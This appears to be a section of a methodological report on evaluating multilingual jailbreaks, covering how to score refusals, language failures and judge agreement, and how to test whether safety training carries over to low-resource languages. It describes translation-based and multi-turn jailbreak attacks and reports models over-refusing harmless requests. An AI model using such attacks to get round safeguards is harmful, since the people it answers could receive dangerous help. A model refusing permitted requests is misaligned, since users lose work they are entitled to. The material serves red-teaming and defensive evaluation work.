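Some answers are hard to classify even with four labels. A bare "I can't help with that" gives no reason, so it could be a refusal or a polite response to a request the model didn't understand. A generic answer, such as a paragraph about the importance of good bookkeeping, might come from a weak model or from a capable one that is withholding the details. It makes sense to record generic answers separately so that readers can see how much the results depend on them.

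### What low harm consisted of in one study

Nawal and colleagues applied labels like these to answers that their main judge had scored as not harmful, in the condition where the request was in English and the models had to answer in the web page's language. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, read the request, the page and the answer and picked a label. These are the results in per cent:

| Models | Language | Refusal | Language deflection | Realization failure | Partly or fully harmful |
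|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open | Chinese | 50.5 | 8.4 | 28.4 | 12.6 |
| Four small open | Hindi | 30.5 | 25.7 | 39.0 | 4.8 |
| Four small open | Igbo | 8.9 | 19.3 | 69.6 | 2.2 |
| Four small open | Swahili | 25.0 | 16.9 | 54.7 | 3.5 |
| Four closed | Chinese | 76.6 | 5.8 | 11.7 | 5.8 |
| Four closed | Hindi | 77.9 | 9.4 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
| Four closed | Igbo | 81.3 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Four closed | Swahili | 90.9 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

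Of the small models' 200 answers in the Chinese and Hindi rows, 40.0% were refusals and 51.5% were deflections or failures. The latter group includes generic answers, which made up 17% of the 200. Not counting them as deflections or failures lowers that share to 34.5%. If every generic answer was a deliberate way of withholding help, refusals would rise to 57%. Generic answers matter less in Igbo and Swahili, because 62.5% of the answers were deflections or failures even without them, and only 17.9% were clear refusals.

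Even when the request and the page were both in English, only 70.1% of small models' non-harmful responses were refusals, and 23.8% were failures to answer.

Refusal was the largest category in every language for the closed models and for the two open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters. But the figures for those two open models depend mostly on Qwen-3.5-27B. Of Gemma-4-31B's 75 non-harmful answers, only 21 were refusals, and GPT-5.4-mini classified 37 of the 75 as partly or fully harmful. Gemma seldom refused in this experiment, so its non-harmful answers were probably mostly borderline cases on which two judges could easily disagree.

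The labels also help explain why the small models' harm rate fell when Nawal and colleagues translated the request instead of the page. The rate dropped from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Refusals hardly changed, at an estimated 25.7% of all answers in English and 24.1% in the other languages, but failures rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

The separate test of whether the models understood each request supports the same conclusion. When requests to reproduce copyrighted text are excluded, harm on the requests that the small models understood was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the four low-resource languages. On the requests they didn't understand, harm was lower in the low-resource languages (53.7%) than in English (63.8%). The models could give harmful help with requests they didn't understand because they were given the harmful web page in English.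 The understanding test and the harmful answers came from separate runs, so this is only an association.

Failure to answer explains much less for the closed models. When they had to answer in Swahili instead of English, refusals rose from 30.6% to 48.3% of the matched answers. Harm fell by only 3.8 points because deflections and failures also fell, by about 14 points. Measuring only the harm rate would therefore miss most of the increase in refusals.

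In Chinese and Hindi, refusals fell by 7.8 and 9.9 points when the models had to use those languages. Across all four languages, fewer refusals account for 36 of the net 103 extra harmful answers in the matched calls. Fewer language deflections account for another 36. For example, a model that has to discuss a Chinese page in English sometimes declines because the page is in Chinese. So perhaps a third of the 7-point increase in harm comes from weaker refusal, and another third from removing a language difficulty.

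All of this depends on GPT-5.4-mini's labels, which nobody has checked against human ones. In the translated-request experiment, when Nawal and colleagues removed the models' names and had the answers labelled again, 94.6% got the same label. This shows that the labels are consistent, but GPT-5.4-mini could have made the same mistakes both times.

### Two languages with the same ASR

Suppose a model gets 100 harmful requests in Zulu and the same 100 in Lao, with these invented results:

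| | Zulu | Lao |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 20 | 20 |
| Refusals | 75 | 25 |
| Language deflections and realization failures | 5 | 55 |
| ASR | 20% | 20% |
| ASR if the failures came to divide like the other answers | 21% | 44% |
| ASR if every failure became harmful help | 25% | 75% |

The last two rows are guesses about a later version of the model that is fluent in both languages but refuses the same requests as before. In Zulu, the ASR can rise only a little, because the model already understands almost everything and refuses most of it. In Lao, the model has refused only 25 requests. The other 55 are untested, and the ASR could be anywhere from 20% to 75%.

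The middle guess is the ratio that Shen and colleagues call the harmful rate:

ASR after the failures are gone = harmful help ÷ (harmful help + refusals)

For Lao, that is 20 ÷ 45, or 44%. This calculation assumes that the requests the model failed on are no easier or harder to refuse than the rest. Nawal and colleagues' results for small models give this assumption some support, since the models' harm rates in English were similar for the requests they later understood in another language (67.9%) and those they didn't (63.8%).

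Fluency could also improve refusals, because a model that reads Lao better may recognize more of the harm, and the ASR might then fall below 20% in both languages. An evaluator can't tell from the current model's answers whether this would happen, but reporting "20%, with 55 answers that were neither help nor refusal" at least tells readers that the Lao result is mostly unknown.

### Counting every non-refusal as a success

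In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) use a scoring rule that errs in the other direction. They translated 385 requests from AdvBench, a widely used English collection of harmful requests, and tested three small open models in 18 languages. They translated each non-English answer back into English and passed it to WildGuard, a model built to judge safety. They counted an attack as successful whenever WildGuard didn't classify the answer as a refusal, so the washing-machine answer would count as a success.

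They do first filter out incoherent answers, dropping any that are under 20 characters, contain too many invalid characters, or seem to be in neither the target language nor English. Nearly every answer passed, which they take as confirmation that differences in ASR reflect real safety failures and not poor output. But the filter only checks whether an answer looks like text in an expected language, so a fluent answer to the wrong question or a copy of the request would also pass.

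With plain translation, their ASR for Llama-3.1-8B was 100% in Yoruba, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 97% in Zulu. The same model understood fewer than a fifth of Nawal and colleagues' requests in Igbo, another Nigerian language with little training text, so it seems very unlikely to have given harmful help with every request in Yoruba.

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, also gave Qwen2.5-7B AdvBench requests in Swahili. They counted only answers that a judge labelled unsafe and got 36%, compared with 96% for Ifebi and colleagues. The scoring rule may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies used different judges and translations, and Atil and colleagues used all 520 AdvBench requests. But if the scoring rule explains most of the gap, more than half of the Swahili answers were neither refusals nor harmful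 help.

In the invented example, counting every non-refusal would give an ASR of 25% in Zulu and up to 75% in Lao, depending on how WildGuard treats language deflections. These figures match the bottom row of the table, which shows the worst case if the model became fluent, but counting this way treats them as measurements of the model's current behavior.

Ifebi and colleagues also study the internal patterns that lead a model to refuse, and for that purpose it is reasonable to check only whether the model refused. "Non-refusal rate" would be a better name for the result. They say that human checks of WildGuard's labels on a random sample found 100% agreement, but they don't give the sample size. Perfect agreement on ten answers would still be compatible with an error rate of about 25%.

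### Judging in the target language or in English

Atil and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each answer in its original language, labelling it safe, unsafe or invalid, because they had found this more accurate in preliminary experiments than back-translating the answers into English. They don't report the results of those experiments.

Native speakers then labelled 100 answers in each of nine languages. Atil and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

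- English 0.86, Spanish 0.82, Chinese 0.76
- German, Korean and Telugu 0.72
- Arabic and Turkish 0.71, Bengali 0.70

None of the human annotators spoke Swahili, although it was one of the ten test languages. It is also unclear whether the agreement figures include GPT-4o as an annotator. If not, they measure agreement among the speakers rather than between the speakers and the GPT-4o judge.

Atil and colleagues labelled invalid answers, which would let them separate safety from inability, but they report only the unsafe rates. All their rates on HarmBench, a set of 200 requests, are multiples of half a per cent, so the denominator must still include the invalid answers, which makes a model look safer. This could affect one of their main findings. English was the safest language and Telugu one of the least safe with plain requests, but the order reversed under an attack that rewrites requests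 in formal logic, with English the least safe and Telugu the safest. Atil and colleagues suggest that models interpret such rewritten requests better in languages they are proficient in. If so, many of the Telugu answers to this attack should be invalid rather than refusals, and publishing the invalid rates would show whether they are.

Back-translation has obvious attractions. Most judges are strongest in English, and researchers can read the translations themselves. But a translator can turn a muddled answer into clear English or a clear answer into a muddle. Nawal and colleagues measured the effect by having GPT-4o judge the same answers before and after translation:

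| Answers | Number | Same label (%) | Judged harmful, original (%) | Judged harmful, translated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo, request in Igbo | 163 | 72.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 |
| Igbo, answer required in Igbo | 169 | 85.8 | 47.9 | 57.4 |
| Swahili, request in Swahili | 148 | 83.1 | 51.4 | 58.8 |
| Swahili, answer required in Swahili | 171 | 90.1 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| Lao, request in Lao | 75 | 82.7 | 49.3 | 58.7 |
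| Haitian Creole, request in Haitian Creole | 76 | 94.7 | 48.7 | 51.3 |

Translation made more answers look harmful in the first three rows, and all three increases are statistically significant. The translator may have cleaned up bad Igbo until it resembled usable advice, or GPT-4o may read Igbo poorly and have missed harm in the original answers. The first explanation favours direct judging and the second favours back-translation. Only someone who reads Igbo could determine which is correct.

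Much of the disagreement concerned mild cases. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and answers scoring 3 or higher counted as harmful. A score of 3 meant that the answer engaged with the request and offered related content without precautions. With a threshold of 4, the labels before and after translation agreed about 90% to 95% of the time in these Igbo and Swahili samples. A judge is also most likely to confuse a generic answer with harmful help at a score of 3.

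Whether the judge reads the original answer or a translation seems to matter much less when the answers are well written. Nawal and colleagues also translated all 1,448 matched answers that the closed models had written in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili, this time with GPT-4.1. GPT-4o gave 95.3% of them the same label as before, and the harm rate fell only from 57.4% to 56.3%. The better translator probably helped as well. An evaluator can therefore judge the original answers, judge the translations as a check, and have a speaker of the language read the answers where the two labels differ.

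### How far the judges agreed with people and with each other

Nawal and colleagues had one native-speaking graduate student per language score 400 answers in English, Chinese and Hindi, without knowing which model had written them. They also had a second AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rescore answers in four low-resource languages. Both comparisons are with GPT-4o:

| Compared with GPT-4o | Language | Agreement (%) | Kappa |
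|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker, exact score from 1 to 5 | English | 85 | 0.720 |
| Native speaker, exact score from 1 to 5 | Chinese | 81 | 0.746 |
| Native speaker, exact score from 1 to 5 | Hindi | 78 | 0.734 |
| Gemini, harmful or not | Swahili | 86.4 | 0.73 |
| Gemini, harmful or not | Haitian Creole | 84.9 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, harmful or not | Igbo | 80.1 | 0.61 |
| Gemini, harmful or not | Lao | 72.7 | 0.49 |

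Kappa corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The version of kappa in the native-speaker rows also penalizes large differences in score more than small ones, so its values can't be compared with those in the Gemini rows. Exact agreement was 7 points lower in Hindi than in English, but kappa was about the same, so these results don't strongly suggest that GPT-4o judged Hindi less accurately than English. With only one speaker per language, though, it's impossible to tell how much of the disagreement came from GPT-4o's errors and how much from the ordinary difference between two people reading the same answer.

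The low-resource languages have no human labels. In each of them, Gemini judged fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o did. In Lao the two disagreed on more than a quarter of the answers, so a harm rate for Lao depends heavily on which model is the judge. A third judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with GPT-4o on 88.5% of the closed models' answers to requests in all seven languages and on 93.3% of the matched answers. However, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 come from the same company and may make the same mistakes.

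### A procedure for the evaluator

The first step is to test the model with harmless requests in the target language. The request pairs that Ifebi and colleagues built would suit this test well. They matched every harmful request with a harmless one that differed only in the harmful phrase, and had people check that the structure and length stayed the same. An evaluator can send such pairs with the same instruction about the answer's language, then ask a speaker of that language which harmless requests got a useful answer in it. Asking the model to summarize requests in English, as Nawal and colleagues did, takes less work but doesn't test whether the model can write the target language.

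The result gives a rough ceiling for the ASR. If a model usefully answers only 45% of harmless requests in Lao, it probably can't give harmful help much more often than that. An ASR of 20% is then nearly half the ceiling. If the model usefully answers 95% of harmless requests, the same ASR is much better evidence that it is refusing. Any refusals of harmless requests should be counted separately, since they come from excessive caution rather than weak Lao.

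Next, speakers of the language should apply the four labels to a sample of the answers to the harmful requests. They should see the original request but not the judge's verdict or the model's name. The sample should include plenty of answers from each of the judge's categories, because a random sample from a model with a 5% ASR will contain hardly any harmful answers. Two speakers are much better than one, even if they overlap on only some of the answers, because their disagreements show how clear the labels are.

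The evaluator should report agreement between the speakers and the judge separately for each language, with the number of answers compared. If they agree on 80 of 100 answers, the 95% interval runs from about 71% to 87%. The percentage alone can also mislead when harmful answers are rare. If only 5% of the answers are harmful, a judge that calls every answer harmless will agree with a speaker 95% of the time, but its kappa will be zero. When harmful answers are oversampled, the evaluator should weight each category back to its true share before calculating percentage agreement or kappa.

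If agreement in a language is poor, the evaluator can have speakers label all the answers, which is realistic for a few hundred answers, and use their labels for the ASR. If no speaker is available, as with Swahili for Atil and colleagues, the evaluator should state alongside the result that only a machine has judged the answers.

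## Testing whether safety training carries over to the target language

If a model gives too much harmful help in Swahili, its developers can train it to refuse harmful requests in Swahili, or train it in English and hope the effect carries over to Swahili. Either way, someone has to test whether the training worked when the model writes in Swahili.

### How newer models do

Translating a single harmful request no longer seems to be enough to make most models answer it. Of the seven models from 2024 and 2025 that Marx and Dunaiski tested in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, only DeepSeek-V3 answered more than 10% of such requests. The samples were small because only 47 of the MultiJail requests passed a check on translation quality. DeepSeek-V3's rate of 17.4% in isiZulu seems to be 8 answers out of 46, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 31%.

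Marx and Dunaiski present the low rates as a large improvement on the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for ChatGPT in Swahili in 2023, but that figure is for requests with an added English jailbreak text. When Deng and colleagues sent only the translated request, as Marx and Dunaiski did, ChatGPT's rate was 7.94%. DeepSeek's rate in Swahili was higher, at 13.0%, so these figures don't show that translation has become a weaker attack in that language. They don't show that it has become a stronger one either, because the 47 requests were the ones that Google Translate handled best.

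Long conversations produced harmful answers much more often. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 conversations from a collection of successful human jailbreaks. Averaged over the seven models, they got harmful answers in 72.7% of the conversations in English, 69.4% in Afrikaans, 62.3% in Swahili, 49.1% in isiZulu and 45.7% in isiXhosa. The comparison favours English because the conversations had already worked in that language, and isiZulu and isiXhosa had more garbled or unrelated answers.

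When native speakers corrected the opening message and adapted the rest of the conversation to each answer, the average rate across all five languages rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. But the English rate also rose by 15 points, with no translation to correct, so adapting the conversation probably explains much of the increase. The speakers also tested only three of the seven models.

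A model that rarely refuses harmful requests can still have a low attack success rate (ASR). In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o Mini refused 47% of harmful requests in English and 1% in Yoruba, and Llama 3.3 70B refused none in Yoruba. Qwen3 32B had the lowest Yoruba ASR, at 1%, because it could interpret almost none of the requests.

For more recent models, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, compared ten African languages with English. They wrote safe and unsafe requests about the same local situations and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the answers. These are some of the average scores out of 100:

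| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap has nearly closed for GPT-5.6 Luna, though the judge comes from the same company. The gap is still wide for the open models. In all four models, the gap in language quality is larger than the gap in safety, and Azime and colleagues warn that badly written answers can be mistaken for refusals.

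### Extending safety training to more languages

In an early attempt, Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50 English examples, about a third of them harmful requests with refusals, and translate all 50 into nine languages. Training ChatGPT on the resulting 500 examples cut its average unsafe rate outside English from 10.19% to 3.95% for plain requests, and from 80.92% to 60.00% for requests with the jailbreak text. When they raised the share of harmful requests in the training data from zero to 100%, the share of safe answers rose from 59.7% to 90.7%, but accuracy on two general language tests fell from 46.7% to 35.3%.

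Producing such data on a large scale is awkward, because a well-trained model may refuse to translate a harmful request. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag get around this by taking the harm out first:

1. A language model finds the words that make an English request harmful and replaces them with labelled blanks. A question about where to buy an illegal drug becomes a question about where to buy [substance].
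2. The model translates this template and writes two paraphrases of it.
3. It fills the blanks in the target language with harmful terms, then separately with harmless ones. "Aspirin" would turn the drug question into a harmless twin. Some versions use local groups, events or institutions.
4. A different model checks the template, the translation and the finished requests, and rejects the bad ones.

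This procedure produced about 1.8 million requests in 44 languages from 2,500 English requests. The researchers set aside 500 of the original requests and everything derived from them for testing. They built a separate test in 60 languages from the 200 HarmBench requests.

The training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, mixed with ordinary instructions. It then learns from pairs of better and worse answers that it wrote itself. These are the results on the HarmBench test, in per cent:

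| Model | ASR before | ASR after imitation | ASR after both stages | Harmless requests refused before | Refused after imitation | Refused after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |

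All four models ended with an ASR below 3%, and safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in the others. The side effects varied by model. Olmo's ASR fell by 18.6 points, but its refusals of harmless requests rose by 17.1. Llama's refusals of harmless requests hardly rose, but its score on school maths problems dropped from 84.0% to 68.5%.

The over-refusal figures may be too high, because safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. When they disagreed, it was often because the softened request still sounded harmful.

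A more serious limitation is that the training and test requests came from the same procedure, so the models may have partly learned to recognize filled-in templates. Tests from other sources gave mixed results. On PolyTox, a safety test, the failure rate rose slightly after both stages, from 4.7% to 5.8% for Apertus-8B and from 4.4% to 6.1% for Llama. On OR-Bench, another set of supposedly harmless requests, Llama's refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, while Apertus-8B's fell from 82.6% to 34.6%. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of the OR-Bench requests deserve a refusal.

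The ASR also can't show that a model learned to refuse in the target language, because refusals in English and garbled answers lower it too.

### Why the effect spreads only partly

One explanation for the spread is that a model uses the same internal machinery to refuse in every language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, discussed earlier, makes this case, but Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in its tests. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. To find the refusal direction for a language, she compared the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests in that language. She then removed each direction in turn and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, in per cent:

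| Request language | Nothing removed | English direction removed | Belarusian removed | Bashkir removed | Tajik removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9 | 99.8 | 93.2 | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 99.8 | 95.5 | 43.9 | 71.9 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 97.7 | 89.5 | 72.2 | 88.6 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 84.6 | 92.0 |

The model already complied with most Bashkir and Tajik requests, so compliance had little room to rise. Ivanova adjusts for this with:

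share of refusals eliminated = (compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (100 − compliance before)

Removing the English refusal direction eliminated 81% of the few refusals in Bashkir and 89% of those in Tajik, so refusal in these languages seems to depend on the same direction as in English.

Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusal in any language. This fits the Bashkir results fairly well but understates the effect of the Tajik direction. By her formula, removing the Tajik direction eliminated about 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. The directions from poorly protected languages seem to have a weak, uneven effect on refusal rather than none.

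"Compliance" here means any answer that WildGuard didn't label a refusal, so a garbled answer in Bashkir would count as compliance. The study covers only one model, and Ivanova relied on her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the translations.

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, are more pessimistic. They studied open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Instead of removing the English direction, they measured how strongly harmful requests activate it:

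retained signal = harmful-minus-harmless difference along the English direction in the target language ÷ the same difference in English

The main results cover three models and four languages. The retained signal was below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations, and sometimes negative. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at about 27%. Rewriting the requests to suit the local culture made little consistent difference.

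Oppong and colleagues also added up the probabilities that a model would begin its answer with each of a list of standard refusals in English or the target language. The total averaged 1.05% for literal translations and 1.15% for the localized versions. They take this to mean that the models fail to start a refusal in over 98.8% of cases.

That reading goes too far because the probability of an exact phrase shrinks with every token. A five-token refusal has a probability of under 8% even if each token has a 60% chance. A model can also refuse in words that aren't on the list. The published table has no English row, so it doesn't show how low the figure would be for a model that refuses reliably.

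The study's two measures also disagree with each other. Hausa had the weakest link to the English direction but the highest probability of refusal (3.57%). Swahili had the strongest link in any model, but its average probability of refusal was only 0.22%.

In one study the English direction controls refusal in Bashkir, and in the other it barely responds to harm in Hausa. Both findings can be right if the languages share a mechanism for refusing but requests in some of them rarely activate it. When Ivanova artificially added the English direction, compliance fell from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the mechanism works at least partly in those languages when something activates it.

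In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced chains of neurons involved in refusal and picked out the ones that English shares with each of nine other languages. Resetting the shared chains in Qwen3-8B to their usual activity on harmless requests raised the ASR on MultiJail from 43.9% to 79.0%, while resetting an equal number of random chains gave 44.1%. They then retrained less than 1% of the parameters in Gemma-2-9B, chosen for their role in these chains. Its average ASR on MultiJail in English and four other languages fell from 12.3% to 2.3%, compared with 11.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

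Researchers still disagree about how much is shared across languages. Oppong and colleagues reject the idea of a universal representation of harm in the languages they tested, while Ivanova sees a gradient from well-protected languages to poorly protected ones. The two studies used different models and had no target language in common, so their results can't resolve the disagreement.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the answer's language. Oppong and colleagues read the models' internal state at the last token of the request, before the models began to answer. The link in *Tongue-Tied* between English in the last layers and safer answers remains a correlation. Training that makes a model better at recognizing harmful Swahili requests may or may not make it better at refusing once it has begun to write Swahili.

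### The before-and-after retest

An evaluator can test whether safety training carries over to Swahili by sending the model the same harmful Swahili requests before and after the training. The evaluator sends each request to each version twice, once with the response language free and once with an instruction to answer in Swahili. A matching set of harmless requests goes through the same four conditions. English versions of both sets, sent without the instruction, show whether the training worked at all. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, the test produces 2,400 answers.

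The evaluator then labels the language and outcome of each answer. These are invented results for the 200 harmful requests in Swahili:

| | Free, before | Free, after | Swahili required, before | Swahili required, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 40 | 12 | 44 | 38 |
| Refusals in Swahili | 60 | 58 | 110 | 112 |
| Refusals in English | 70 | 110 | 10 | 14 |
| Deflections and failures | 30 | 20 | 36 | 36 |
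| ASR | 20% | 6% | 22% | 19% |

The training cut the ASR by 14 points in the free condition but by only 3 points when Swahili was required, a difference that testing only the free condition would miss. The model has mostly learned to switch to English and refuse, which protects people who write to it normally but leaves its Swahili answers almost as harmful as before.

Other patterns would suggest different conclusions:

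| Change after training | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| ASR falls in both conditions, Swahili refusals rise, and harmless requests still get useful answers | The training carries over to Swahili answers |
| ASR falls in English but in neither Swahili condition | The training worked but didn't carry over |
| ASR falls only when Swahili is required | The free answers may already have been English refusals, with little room to improve |
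| ASR falls, but refusals of harmless requests rise by a similar amount | The model has become more cautious about everything |
| ASR falls because failures rise, not refusals | The training has damaged the model's Swahili |
| ASR stays the same, but refusals replace failures | Safety has improved in a way the ASR can't show |

Olmo's results with the templates resemble the general caution in the fourth row. Azime and colleagues got a result similar to the last row when they fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on their own data. Many answers that had failed because of poor language became proper refusals or redirections. They also trained a refusal detector whose F1 is above 90 in their African languages, compared with below 70 for an existing detector, so software can do some of this labelling.

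The harmless requests need the same care as the harmful ones. In *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak benchmark for African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless requests. Refusal rates did not clearly differ between English and the African languages, but off-target answers were more common in the African languages. Without measuring refusals before training, an evaluator could easily blame the training for refusals that were already there. A speaker of the target language should confirm that each request is harmless, and at least some requests should come from a different source than the training data.

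Because both versions receive the same requests, the evaluator can count how many answers changed. If harmful answers fall from 40 to 24 out of 200, with 22 answers improving and 6 getting worse, the ASR falls by 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 13. The evaluator needs a larger sample to show that the ASR fell more in one condition than in the other.

If a model's attack success rate (ASR) is only 2% before safety training, there is almost no improvement to measure. Testing only the requests that worked on the old version raises the starting rate, but it can bias the comparison because answers vary from one run to the next. If the evaluator picks a request that gets harmful help half the time because it worked once, and counts that run as the "before" measurement, the model will on average seem safer afterward even if the training did nothing. The evaluator can avoid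 this by selecting requests on one run of the old version and taking the "before" measurement from a fresh one.

Long conversations are another way to raise the starting ASR. The user's messages should follow a fixed script, since a person who adapts to the answers will have a different conversation with each version. The evaluator should also check the language of every answer, because a model that begins in Swahili may have switched to English by the fifth turn.

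Someone outside the company can usually compare only two public releases, which may differ in much more than safety training. The retest then measures the effect of the whole update. If the new version also writes better Swahili, its attack success rate could rise even if its refusals have improved.
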